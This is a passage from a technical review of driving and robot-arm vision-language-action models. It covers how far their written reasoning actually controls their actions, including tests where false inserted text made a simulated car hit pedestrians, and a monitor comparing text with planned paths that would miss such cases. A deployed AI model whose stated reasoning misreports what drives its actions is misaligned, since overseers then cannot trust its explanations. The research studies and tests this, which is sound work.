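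LoRA, which freezes the original weights, did not prevent the loss. Qwen2.5-VL-3B kept 64.6% of its object score with LoRA and 64.3% when training changed all its weights. Four of the six models that Mao, Wang and colleagues trained with LoRA also got worse at the traffic questions.

As with CausalDriveBench, the measured loss may overstate the real one, because a model that has learned to give short driving answers may see a rock and not mention it. In an extreme case from robotics, *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-VL only on robot movements lowered its score on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about objects in images, from 88.87% to 0.04%. A model that guessed at random without the images would get about half of these questions right, so a score near zero means that the trained model had stopped giving usable answers and is weak evidence of what it could still see.

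Something similar may explain why Alpamayo's answers can improve without retraining. Mammen and colleagues used a method that strengthens the parts of an image the model already attends to. Alpamayo-1.5 gained 7.4 points on the theory questions and 8.0 on the nuScenes questions with clean images, though it lost 4.1 on questions about distances and directions. The model seems to have had useful visual information that it wasn't fully using. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) makes the same distinction for driving. When a planner ignores an obstacle, the network may have failed to register it, or may have registered it without connecting it to the planned path.

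The 7-billion-parameter version of Impromptu-VLA came second on CausalDriveBench. Fine-tuning raised its score on traffic questions by half but lowered its score for noticing important objects by a third. The smaller version predicts recorded paths on nuScenes to within about 30 centimetres, with or without an image, but collides in most of NeuroNCAP's dangerous encounters.

Mao, Wang and colleagues reduced the losses with the Drive Expert Adapter, which keeps the original model frozen and selects small trained modules to suit the scene and the question. With the adapter, Qwen2.5-VL-3B kept 79% of its object score and gave better traffic answers than any other version of the model. More varied training data probably help too. Models trained on many driving datasets generally kept more than those trained on one, though they also started from different original models. Robot developers often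 mix general images and questions into the training data. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes this as the most common effective strategy but notes that the right proportion is hard to find, and in *TwinBrainVLA*'s experiment an equal mixture did not prevent the loss.

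## Does the car do what the reasoning says?

A driving model can correctly describe an obstacle in its reasoning and still plan a path that ignores it. It can also output "stop for the pedestrian" and then stop, although the sentence played no part in the decision. Several studies from 2026 tested for both problems and found that stated and executed actions often disagree, and that the text's influence on the path varies greatly between models. The results conflict most for Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5. Its path hardly depended on its reasoning text in some experiments, but in another the text caused it to hit a pedestrian.

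### Agreement without influence

A model's reasoning text can match the car's path without controlling it. If a model generates text about stopping behind a delivery truck and the car stops, the network may have used the images to produce the text and the path independently. To test this, a researcher can keep the images, replace the text with a statement that the lane is clear, and see whether the car still stops.

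Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) make this argument formally in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* They distinguish functional reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Under their strictest definition of faithfulness, each step of the reasoning depends only on the step before it, and the path depends only on the manoeuvre stated at the end. Replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" must therefore produce a right turn. They show that a model meeting this definition always produces text and paths that are consistent with each other. However, consistency does not prove that a model meets the definition, because it can compute its path separately and write an explanation that happens to match. A safe car should not meet the definition in full, since its cameras could then no longer correct a wrong sentence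 in the reasoning.

A driving model's explanation can match its actions without influencing them, as Xiaomi's OneVL shows. OneVL computes its path from internal numerical states, and an extra decoder turns those states into an explanation, so the written words can't affect the path. Yet when Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) compared stated with executed actions in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, OneVL's matched more often than those of the three other driving models they tested.

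### How often the car carries out the stated actions

Wagner and colleagues built a dataset called KITScenes LongTail for this comparison. It has 1,000 nine-second recordings from southern Germany, chosen for events such as road closures, accidents, construction work, snow and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. They tested ten models on 400 of the recordings. Before writing a five-second path for each scene, the prompted models had to state four actions: an acceleration command and a steering command for the first three seconds, and another pair for the last two.

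Simple rules convert the planned path into the same kind of commands. At city speeds, an average acceleration or deceleration of up to 0.6 metres per second squared counts as maintaining speed, between 0.6 and 2.5 counts as slight acceleration or deceleration, and above 2.5 counts as strong. A sideways shift of less than 0.5 metres counts as steering straight, and a shift of 1.5 metres or more counts as a full steer to the left or right.

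For the text, a small language model turns each passage into a list of numbers $z$, called an embedding, and the program chooses the action whose reference embedding $\mu_c$ is most similar:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{c}\, \cos(z, \mu_c).$$

The coherence score is the share of actions for which the text and the path fall into the same category. In the truck scene, a model might write "decelerate slightly" and plan to slow from 11 to 9.5 metres per second over three seconds, a deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared. The rules classify a deceleration that small as maintaining speed, so they count a mismatch, although many readers would call the text accurate.

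The planning scores in the table run from 0 to 10 and depend on which reference path the plan resembles. A plan gets 10 for resembling the human driver's path, 7 for the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed, 4 for a reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction, 1 for leaving the road and 0 for a crash. A plan that resembles none of the references gets 3.5. Jerky or winding paths lose up to two points. The last column gives the score when a separate motion model carries out the stated actions.

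| Model | All four actions match | Single actions that match | Planning score | Score from stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 29% | 59% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 39% | 77% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 61% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 56% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 67% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 77% | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 50% | 2.15 | 3.49 |
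| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 73% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 71% | 4.18 | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 61% | 3.57 | 3.89 |

No model carried out all its stated actions in much more than half of the scenes, and Molmo2-ER did so in only 3%. Asking the general-purpose models to reason in Spanish or Chinese made little difference. The test is strict because all four actions must match. If each action matches 77% of the time, independently of the others, all four match only 35% of the time.

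The figures for the Alpamayo models may also overstate the problem. Wagner and colleagues ran the driving models in their usual format, which for Alpamayo is a single sentence. A sentence like "Nudge left because a truck blocks the lane" doesn't mention speed in the last two seconds, so some mismatches may involve actions the model never stated. Other mismatches are near misses. When the program also accepted the second most similar action, the share of matches rose from 61% to 72% for Alpamayo 1.5 and from 56% to 67% for Alpamayo 2.

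### Whether the text or the path is better

When the text and the path disagree, either could be the better plan. To find out which is better, Wagner and colleagues gave the stated actions to a kinematic bicycle model, a standard simplification that treats a car as having one front and one rear wheel. The bicycle model gives each command a fixed size. At city speeds, "decelerate slightly" means slowing at 1.3 metres per second squared, and "steer slightly to the left" means a shift of about 1 metre.

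This raised the planning score of eight of the ten models. The gain is clear for six of them, but for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash it is no larger than the variation between runs. Wagner and colleagues conclude that most of the models are "a good planner trapped behind a bad decoder". However, the motion model may account for some of the gain. The researchers had tuned it to match human paths on their training scenarios, so it produces smooth, plausible driving from almost any commands. Molmo2-ER, which often copied the car's past positions into its answer instead of planning, gained the most. A fairer comparison would also convert each model's own path into four commands, run those through the same motion model, and check whether the stated commands still scored better.

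The two Alpamayo models got worse by 0.39 and 0.37 points. When their stated actions and paths disagreed, the stated action was better only 46% and 38% of the time, excluding ties. They also planned better than the other models tested, so their paths differ from their text partly because the paths are better.

Wagner and colleagues then hid the reasoning from Alpamayo's path decoder and cut it short in AutoVLA and OneVL. Alpamayo 1.5's score rose from 4.69 to 4.81, AutoVLA's from 3.13 to 3.30 and Alpamayo 2's from 5.06 to 5.10, while OneVL's fell from 3.91 to 3.85. They also made the two Alpamayo models' word choices increasingly random, until the text was a jumble of fragments, symbols and foreign characters. The text no longer matched the paths, but most paths remained sensible.

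Removing the text left the average planning score unchanged, but the plans themselves could still have changed. The median score was 3.5 for both Alpamayo models, which is what a plan gets when it resembles none of the references. If removing the text moved such a plan by a metre or two, the plan would often still resemble none of them and get 3.5 again. The experiment therefore shows only that the text did not make these models' plans better on average.

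### Better scores on rare scenes

In the same study, reasoning models handled rare scenes better than models that don't reason. UniAD and DMAD plan a path from images without using language, and Epona plans by predicting future images.

| Model | Reasons | Planning score | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | 10.9 m |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | 10.0 m |
| Epona | No | 2.74 | 17.7 m |
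| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 22.1 m |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 3.7 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 3.3 m |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 2.5 m |

Reasoning is only one of many differences between these models. The Alpamayo models are far larger than UniAD and learned from much more driving data. UniAD was developed on nuScenes, where cars rarely exceed 60 km/h, so a motorway at night is a bigger change for it. AutoVLA also reasons, but it did worse than UniAD and DMAD on both measures.

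In the removal experiment, Alpamayo 1.5 still scored 4.81 with its reasoning text hidden, well above every model that doesn't reason. This is the best reason to doubt that written reasoning produced the advantage. Training on explanations may have improved the model, as CoT4AD's results suggest can happen, but this comparison can't separate that effect from the effects of model size and data.

### Changing the meaning of the text

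In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues measured how far the path moves when the text changes, not whether it gets better. Song and colleagues had run a similar test earlier, in which swapping the decision barely affected their own model's score. Manalu and colleagues tested four released models with five edits: deleting the reasoning, replacing it with meaningless characters of the same length, inserting the decision from another scene, having a language model rewrite the decision into a different one, and negating the decision with a fixed template. A rewritten decision might move the stopped truck to the other side of the lane and tell the car to pass it on the wrong side.

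Any change of wording can move a path slightly, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{para}}, a_{\text{self}}).$$

$D$ is the average distance between two paths, $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path the model produces after its own text, $a_T$ is the path after an edit to that text, and $a_{\text{para}}$ is the path after a paraphrase of it. If the edit moves the path by 0.8 metres and the paraphrase moves it by 0.2 metres, the change in meaning accounts for 0.6 metres.

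To judge whether such a shift is large, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. For Alpamayo 1.5, it moved 3.28 metres on average. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the same model's response to blank cameras. ORION's results come from nuScenes, and the others from a driving dataset that Nvidia released.

| Model | Text deleted | Meaningless characters | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
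|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more when normal text was missing than when its meaning changed, and AutoVLA did the same on nuScenes. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded substantially to all three changes of meaning, and deleting its text had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

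Manalu and colleagues consider even the 19% small, but blanking the cameras removes almost all the model's information about the road, while the edit changes one decision. The rewritten decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 0.64 metres on average and its endpoint by 2.1 metres. The average shift is not small on the road, since the driver who passed the delivery truck had only 0.6 metres to spare. A low percentage isn't always a fault either, because a false statement should have less effect on a model that compares its text with the images. The measure also ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether the path moved the way the new text described.

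In a separate test using unedited text, Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which a model's text described an upcoming move to the left or right, and checked whether the planned path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes from nuScenes and 66 of 74 from Nvidia's dataset. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance. The median endpoints of Alpamayo 1.5's "left" and "right" paths were 1 centimetre apart, compared with 7 metres for AutoVLA.

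AutoVLA's path therefore usually agrees with its text but depends little on what the text means, which suggests that both mostly respond to the same images and route command. The measurement may partly explain the Alpamayo result. Alpamayo often writes about a "nudge", a small movement within or just outside the lane, but the endpoint also depends on the shape of the road. At 11 metres per second, a car following a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres ends up about 5 metres to the right after 6.4 seconds. If it nudges 1 metre to the left round a truck on the way, it still ends well to the right, so the test counts a contradiction.

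Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the text depends on the images. They used image-editing software to erase the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. None of the texts that the models then wrote cited the missing object as present, but the paths did not always follow the new texts. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left, but its path stayed about the same. The text seems to follow the images better than the path follows the text, though the researchers don't report how often the path failed to change with the text.

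### Shuffled words and false warnings

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) tested ORION and the two Alpamayo models in the CARLA simulator. They first measured how often the change of speed described in a model's text matched the one it commanded. ORION's matched in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation and the distance to the hazard. Alpamayo 1.5's matched in as few as 13% of cases on the approach to a stopped car. Much of this disagreement arose because the model braked early and was already crawling while its text still described slowing down.

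They then replaced the text while the car was on an empty city street. To check the method, they took out each model's own text and put it back unchanged, and the path did not change. For ORION, they used several replacements, including text the model had once written just before braking.

| Text given to ORION | Change in planned distance over 3 seconds | Average speed when driving |
|---|---|---|
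| Its own text | 0 m | 6.5 m/s |
| Text from a moment when it braked | −0.43 m | 5.4 m/s |
| The same words in random order | −0.42 m | 5.4 m/s |
| The word "depicts", 150 times per answer | −3.72 m | 3.5 m/s |
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane, so stop | +0.19 m | 8.2 m/s |
| The traffic light is red, so stop | +0.22 m | 8.2 m/s |

The text clearly affected ORION's driving, but not through its meaning. Shuffling the words changed nothing, and warnings of a pedestrian or a red light made the car go faster. Training may have linked particular kinds of driving to words such as "depicts", which appeared in every text that ORION wrote on this street. Since ORION's training data came from CARLA, unfamiliar graphics can't explain the result, which also matches what Manalu and colleagues found for ORION on real images.

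An intervention therefore needs more than one kind of replacement. A researcher who tried only the text from the braking moment would see the car slow down and conclude that ORION follows its reasoning, even though that text recommended maintaining speed.

Alpamayo 1.5's planned path changed with the meaning of its reasoning text. A sentence about a pedestrian in the lane shortened the planned two-second path by 0.35 metres, and one about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 metres. A sentence recommending acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These small changes added up when the car drove with the false text at every step. After 5.9 seconds of warnings about a stationary car, it was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. On a suburban route, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four attempts after its text described obstacles that weren't there, such as speed bumps and animals.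 When the researchers replaced that text with a statement that the road was clear, it finished the route every time.

Alpamayo-R1's path also moved in the right direction, but the two warnings shortened it by only 0.04 and 0.07 metres. Nguyen and colleagues credit the difference to reinforcement fine-tuning, which in Alpamayo 1.5 included a reward for agreement between text and path. That is plausible, and Manalu and colleagues also found that Alpamayo 1.5 responded more consistently to meaning. But Manalu and colleagues write that the two models differ only in this last stage of training, while Nguyen and colleagues write that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data.

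In the most serious test, the simulated road had an obstacle on it, but the text given to Alpamayo 1.5 described the road as clear and recommended accelerating. With its own text, the model always stopped. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it stopped in all four trials when the obstacle was a car filling the lane.

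Nguyen and colleagues infer that the text can override the cameras only when the obstacle isn't visually prominent. Four trials can't establish the exact rates, and the difference between 4 of 4 and 3 of 4 doesn't show whether a pedestrian's position matters. The contrast between the pedestrian near the kerb and the stopped car is stronger evidence, because a split this clean would occur about 3% of the time if the true rates were equal. The cause could still be something other than size, such as how well Alpamayo recognises CARLA's pedestrians.

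### Why the results on Alpamayo 1.5 differ

A smaller experiment by Chembu and colleagues adds to the disagreement. They took one nuScenes scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light, and gave the models five explanations that contradicted one another. These said that a pedestrian was approaching, that the light had turned red, or that the car should accelerate, turn left or turn right. Alpamayo 1.5's planned path looked the same for all five. OpenREAD's paths didn't change with the explanation either when it had the camera images, but they began to differ when the researchers hid the images, and differed more when they also hid the car's motion history.

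| Study | What changed | Scenes | Like the training data? | Sample | Yardstick | Result for Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner and colleagues | Text hidden from the path decoder | Rare events on German roads | Partly: real video, another team's car | 400 scenarios, 3 runs | Average planning score | Rose from 4.69 to 4.81 |
| Manalu and colleagues | Meaning of the stated decision | Real driving from Nvidia's dataset | Yes | Up to 349 events, 3 runs | Shift of the path, relative to blank cameras | 14% to 19% |
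| Manalu and colleagues | Nothing | Real driving from Nvidia's dataset | Yes | 155 scenes | Path ends on the stated side | 71 of 155 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | False warning of an obstacle | Empty street in CARLA | No | 7 runs of 38 steps | Planned distance over 2 seconds | 0.35 to 0.39 m shorter |
| Nguyen and colleagues | False statement that the road is clear | CARLA road with an obstacle | No | 4 trials per obstacle | Collisions | Pedestrian near kerb 4, in mid-lane 3, stopped car 0 |
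| Chembu and colleagues | Five contradictory explanations | One junction from nuScenes | Partly: real images, another dataset | 1 scene | Visual comparison of paths | No visible change |

Most of these results are compatible, because removing a text can affect the model differently from contradicting it. If the text repeats what the images already show, the model loses no information without it, but a false text adds something that the images don't contain. Manalu and colleagues found that deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text had no more effect than paraphrasing it, while changing its meaning in the same scenes moved the path. A wrong text could therefore still do harm, even though Alpamayo 1.5 plans just as well without its text.

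Manalu and colleagues call the influence of the text weak and Nguyen and colleagues call it strong, but they disagree partly about wording, since the effects are of similar size. A constant deceleration that shortens the distance travelled by 0.39 metres over two seconds would shorten it by about 4 metres over the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo usually plans. The rewritten decisions in Manalu and colleagues' test moved the endpoint by about 2 metres. The comparison is rough because the texts and speeds differed, but it suggests that the effect in CARLA was only about twice as large. Nguyen and colleagues compared the effect with its own variation from step to step, which makes a small but regular change look strong, while Manalu and colleagues compared it with the effect of losing all the cameras, which makes almost any change look weak.

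A larger effect in CARLA would also be expected, because Nvidia trained Alpamayo on real video, and artificial graphics probably weaken its vision and give the text more influence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper limits. The collisions show that false text can override Alpamayo 1.5's camera input, but not how often this would happen on a real street.

The result from Chembu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the other findings. Strong visual evidence could explain why the false text had no effect while the model could see the green light, but not why the paths also stayed close together when the researchers hid both the images and the ego history, leaving the text as almost the only source of information about the scene. Either Alpamayo 1.5 ignores text completely then, or the replacement text never reached the part of the model that computes the path.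 This result comes from a single scene, so the larger experiments deserve much more weight.

### Informative reasoning passes on its errors

If a model's path follows its text, engineers can read the text to learn why the car acted, and better reasoning will produce better driving. But the car will also act on false statements in the text. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. In their tests, ORION invented objects in 50% to 72% of its texts when a pedestrian stood or walked in the lane, and close to a red light it named the wrong colour in almost half of the texts that mentioned the light. ORION can still drive reasonably despite these errors because the meaning of the text doesn't affect its path, but this also means the text can't explain why the car acted.

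Alpamayo 1.5 made fewer mistakes of this kind, but its mistakes matter more. The invented speed bumps on the suburban route delayed the car, while the statement that the road was clear led to collisions. The researchers had inserted that statement, but the model could write something similar itself if it overlooked a pedestrian.

According to the coupling formula, tighter coupling helps only when the reasoning is more reliable than the direct response. In the tests with the motion model, AutoVLA's stated actions scored higher than its paths, so it would probably do better if its paths followed those actions. The Alpamayo models' stated actions scored lower than their paths, so forcing the paths to follow the text would make them worse until the models' reasoning improved.

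Executing the stated actions through a motion model ties the car's path most tightly to the text. Wagner and colleagues recommend designs of this kind, in which a language model issues commands and conventional software carries them out. The text then determines the path, so researchers only have to check whether the commands are good. However, a small set of fixed commands loses a lot of detail. At city speeds, "steer slightly to the left" shifts the car by about 1 metre, however much room the truck takes up. Even when the researchers gave the motion model commands extracted from human drivers' paths, the planning score was 5.93 out of 10, compared with 5.06 for Alpamayo 2 without this restriction.

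Another approach is to improve the reasoning and its coupling to the car's path together. Rewarding better paths isn't enough. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare 200 pairs of explanations from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, and the paths often improved even though the explanations stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a driving model with a critic that checks five links: scene to description, description to justification, justification to manoeuvre, manoeuvre to path, and justification to path. The critic would penalise a text that describes an empty road when a pedestrian is visible, even if the car's path matched the text.

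The researchers used editing software to alter images of rare situations and measured how strongly models responded to the changes. For instance, a model that changes lanes because of a fallen tree should go straight on when the tree is erased. The trained model responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading existing model. But a model can choose its path directly from the edited image without using the reasoning text, so this result is evidence of better driving in rare scenes and only indirect evidence that the reasoning controls the car.

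A car could also check its text against its planned path while driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies such a monitor and notes that the two are hard to compare, because the text refers to things in the scene, such as a pedestrian the car should yield to, while the path is only a list of coordinates. False alarms would also be a problem, because by Wagner and colleagues' strict measure, text and path disagree in about 85% of scenes for the Alpamayo models, and in most of those disagreements the path is at least as good as the text. The monitor would miss the most dangerous case in the CARLA tests, in which the text described the road as clear and the car accelerated towards a pedestrian, because text and path agreed.

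Catching that error requires comparing the text with the camera images. Nguyen and colleagues suggest detecting invented statements before they reach the part of the model that computes the path, or limiting the text's influence on decisions that affect safety. One possible limit would allow the text to slow the car but not to cancel braking based on the images. This would have prevented the collisions with the pedestrians, but the car on the suburban route would still have stopped for speed bumps that weren't there.

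## Evidence from robots other than cars

Matched physical trials are much easier to run with robot arms than with cars, because an arm can attempt the same task a hundred times with written reasoning and a hundred times without it, and a failed attempt usually does little harm. In these trials, robots succeeded considerably more often on unfamiliar tasks when they reasoned before acting, although much of the gain remained when they were trained on reasoning but wrote none during the task. Fine-tuned arms often failed when an object or a camera moved. Planners for household robots rarely refused dangerous instructions, even when they reasoned first.

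### Embodied chain of thought

Many robot arms run on vision-language-action models like those in cars. The model receives a camera image and an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate", outputs a small movement of the gripper, and repeats this until it succeeds or runs out of time.

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a robot-control model to write out a fixed series of steps before each movement. The model restates the task, lists a plan, names the current subtask and gives the direction in which the gripper should move. It then gives the gripper's position in the image and draws a box around each object, so its reasoning has to use what is in the scene. In a task involving a carrot, it might write that the gripper still has to reach the carrot, which is to its left, so the arm should move left.

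The model has the same design as OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and learned from 60,000 demonstrations on one type of robot arm. Software added the reasoning to the demonstrations afterwards, using a detector to find the objects and Google's Gemini to write the plans. The direction of movement came from the recorded motion, so part of each explanation summarised the answer, as with EMMA.

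The three models in the table learned from the same demonstrations. Each made 314 attempts on a real robot arm, many of them with unfamiliar objects or instructions.

| Model | Success, familiar camera position | Success, new camera position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, no reasoning | 44% | 30% |
| Reasons about subtasks only | 48% | 48% |
| Full embodied chain of thought | 66% | 64% |

The full version gained an average of 28 points over OpenVLA, far more than chance would explain. With the familiar camera position, success at "put the edible object in the bowl" rose from 25% to 88%, but success at putting a mushroom in a tall cup fell from 80% to 30%.

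Zawalski and colleagues also tested whether the arm followed the model's written reasoning. On some of the hardest tasks, where the model succeeded 32% of the time, a person could interrupt once with a hint, such as where the screwdriver was. ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning to include the hint, and the arm used the new text for five steps. Success rose by 48 percentage points. OpenVLA benefited less from the same kind of help in its instruction. The result shows that the text influenced the arm, but not that the model's own reasoning was useful, because the hints contained new information.

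DriveMind's trajectories hardly responded to a changed decision. This arm probably differs partly because it receives only an image and an instruction, with no record of its recent motion. It can't succeed by continuing that motion, so its reasoning has more to contribute.

### Training on reasoning and writing it

In the 2024 experiment, the reasoning model both trained on explanations and wrote them while acting. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) separated these two changes. One model first learned to write reasoning and then trained on actions alone. Another trained on reasoning followed by actions, but some examples left out the reasoning so that the model could skip it when acting. Another version wrote empty tokens, which gave it more computation but no content.

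Each model made 13,500 simulated attempts at LIBERO-90, a set of 90 household tasks, and the four most important versions each made 111 attempts on a real robot arm.

| Training | Writes reasoning while acting | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Reasoning first, then actions | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Both together, reasoning sometimes missing | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
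| Both together | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Actions with 100 empty tokens | Empty tokens only | 63.9% | Not tested |

In simulation, models trained on reasoning improved just as much without writing it out. On the real arm, the version that wrote out its reasoning gained 27 points, while the two that didn't write it out gained 10 and 19. The difference between 27 and 19 could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that the simulated tasks were uniform enough for a model to absorb the reasoning completely, while the real ones were more varied. When the arm had to reach for ketchup, a wrench or a mallet, the version that wrote out its reasoning succeeded in 67% of attempts, and the other two in 0% and 22%.

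The empty tokens lowered success, so extra computation alone did not help. This is consistent with the theory that reasoning allows more steps of computation, because empty tokens can't pass intermediate results from one step to the next.

Later studies disagree about how much writing out the reasoning matters. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), from Xiaomi and several universities, supports training a model on reasoning without having it write the reasoning out. In a small simulated test, adding a description of the goal, the plan or the subtask lowered the success rate by about 1 percentage point each. Adding the direction of movement raised it by 4.1 points from a base of 19.0%, and the full set of descriptions raised it by 8.2. Short action labels also accounted for much of the benefit in Nvidia's driving tests.

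When the model wrote its reasoning before acting, training it on text from more robots eventually made it worse, because errors in the text carried over to the movement. ERVLA, a model designed to avoid this, trains on reasoning but acts without writing it. On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test with altered scenes, ERVLA succeeded in 86.9% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for a version trained without reasoning. Other parts of the design mattered at least as much, since a version that kept the reasoning but lacked an extra training task, proposing and scoring movements, reached only 61.9%.

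In *R³*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found more benefit from written reasoning. Their model, built on Qwen3.5-4B, reasons about a table of coloured blocks and then gives a short instruction, such as "push the blue cube to the green star", to a separate program that moves a simulated arm. The model first learned from reasoning written by Gemini 3 Flash. Reinforcement fine-tuning then rewarded it for instructions that matched an expert's. When the researchers stopped the finished model from reasoning, its success rate at arranging blocks in a V fell from 69.2% to 20.3%.

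That drop overstates the value of reasoning. The model had always reasoned in training, which penalised very short answers, so it had not been trained to act without text. The table averages results over all tasks and includes models that learned to give instructions without reasoning.

| Version | Nine training tasks | Five new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on instructions only | 45.2% | 31.6% |
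| Trained on reasoning, then on instructions only | 47.2% | 34.0% |
| R³, prevented from reasoning | 30.2% | 35.6% |
| R³, reasoning | 49.7% | 39.9% |

On the training tasks, R³ without its reasoning did much worse than models trained to work without any, so the second row is the better comparison. With its reasoning, R³ scored 2.5 points higher than that row on training tasks and 5.9 points higher on new ones. Some of that advantage may come from reinforcement fine-tuning, which the models in the first two rows did not receive. The results still suggest that writing out reasoning helps on unfamiliar tasks, as it did on Chen and colleagues' real robot arm.

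Task length also matters. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) tested a real two-armed robot that reasons in both words and predicted images, with 20 attempts per task. Every version of the system hung up a cup 90% of the time. On long tasks, such as making breakfast, the full version beat the words-only and images-only versions by 25 to 40 percentage points.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that chain of thought can make stronger robot models worse. The coupling formula predicts this decline for models that already act well. In the paper's intervention, text written before the action strongly influenced the decision.

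### Moved objects, moved cameras and changed instructions

Robot models score very high on the standard LIBERO benchmark, but its test tasks repeat its training tasks with only tiny shifts in object positions. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of the scene at a time and tested ten fine-tuned models. The table gives the success rates of three of them.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
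|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera position or angle | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Arm's starting position | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest are large. For example, the camera can move to twice its original distance. A second camera on the robot's wrist made OpenVLA-OFT more robust, and a version without one succeeded only 16.8% of the time after the main camera moved.

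The models performed fairly well when instructions were reworded, partly because they made little use of the instructions. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks, though much worse on long tasks. When they changed the requested item from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the robot arm tended to fetch the soup anyway. With black camera images, the models failed almost every time, whereas some driving models kept nearly all of their scores on recorded scenes.

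*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports even larger failures. OpenVLA, π0 and the newer π0.5 all scored above 90% on the standard tasks. When the researchers moved objects further from their usual places, OpenVLA and π0 scored zero on one group of tasks, while π0.5 scored 38%. In some trials, the arm closed its gripper where a missing bottle normally stood, and it made almost the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. One model could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, but failed when given both tasks in a single instruction.

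LIBERO-Plus reports smaller drops in performance when the layout changes, probably because many of its changes only add objects, which several models successfully ignored. Both studies found that moving the target lowers performance far more. Fine-tuning had taught the robot-arm models where an object usually was, a shortcut comparable to a driving model's use of its ego history.

More varied training reduces some of these weaknesses. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on 20,000 more demonstrations with altered scenes, and its overall success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but from a new starting position it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same software generated the training and test scenes, so the gain may be smaller for kinds of change that the training didn't include.

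Newer models are much more robust even without such training. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an overall score of 84.6% for π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports a model that scored 98.2% on the original tasks and 87.8% on the altered ones, a loss of about 10 points, compared with about 27 for OpenVLA-OFT. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements remain difficult.

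Writing out reasoning did not protect older models from these changes. In ERVLA's comparison, the embodied chain-of-thought model from 2024 scored 24.3% overall and 0.3% when the camera moved. Its design is older than most of the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but naming objects and drawing boxes around them was not enough to make the model reliable under these changes.

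### Dangerous household tasks

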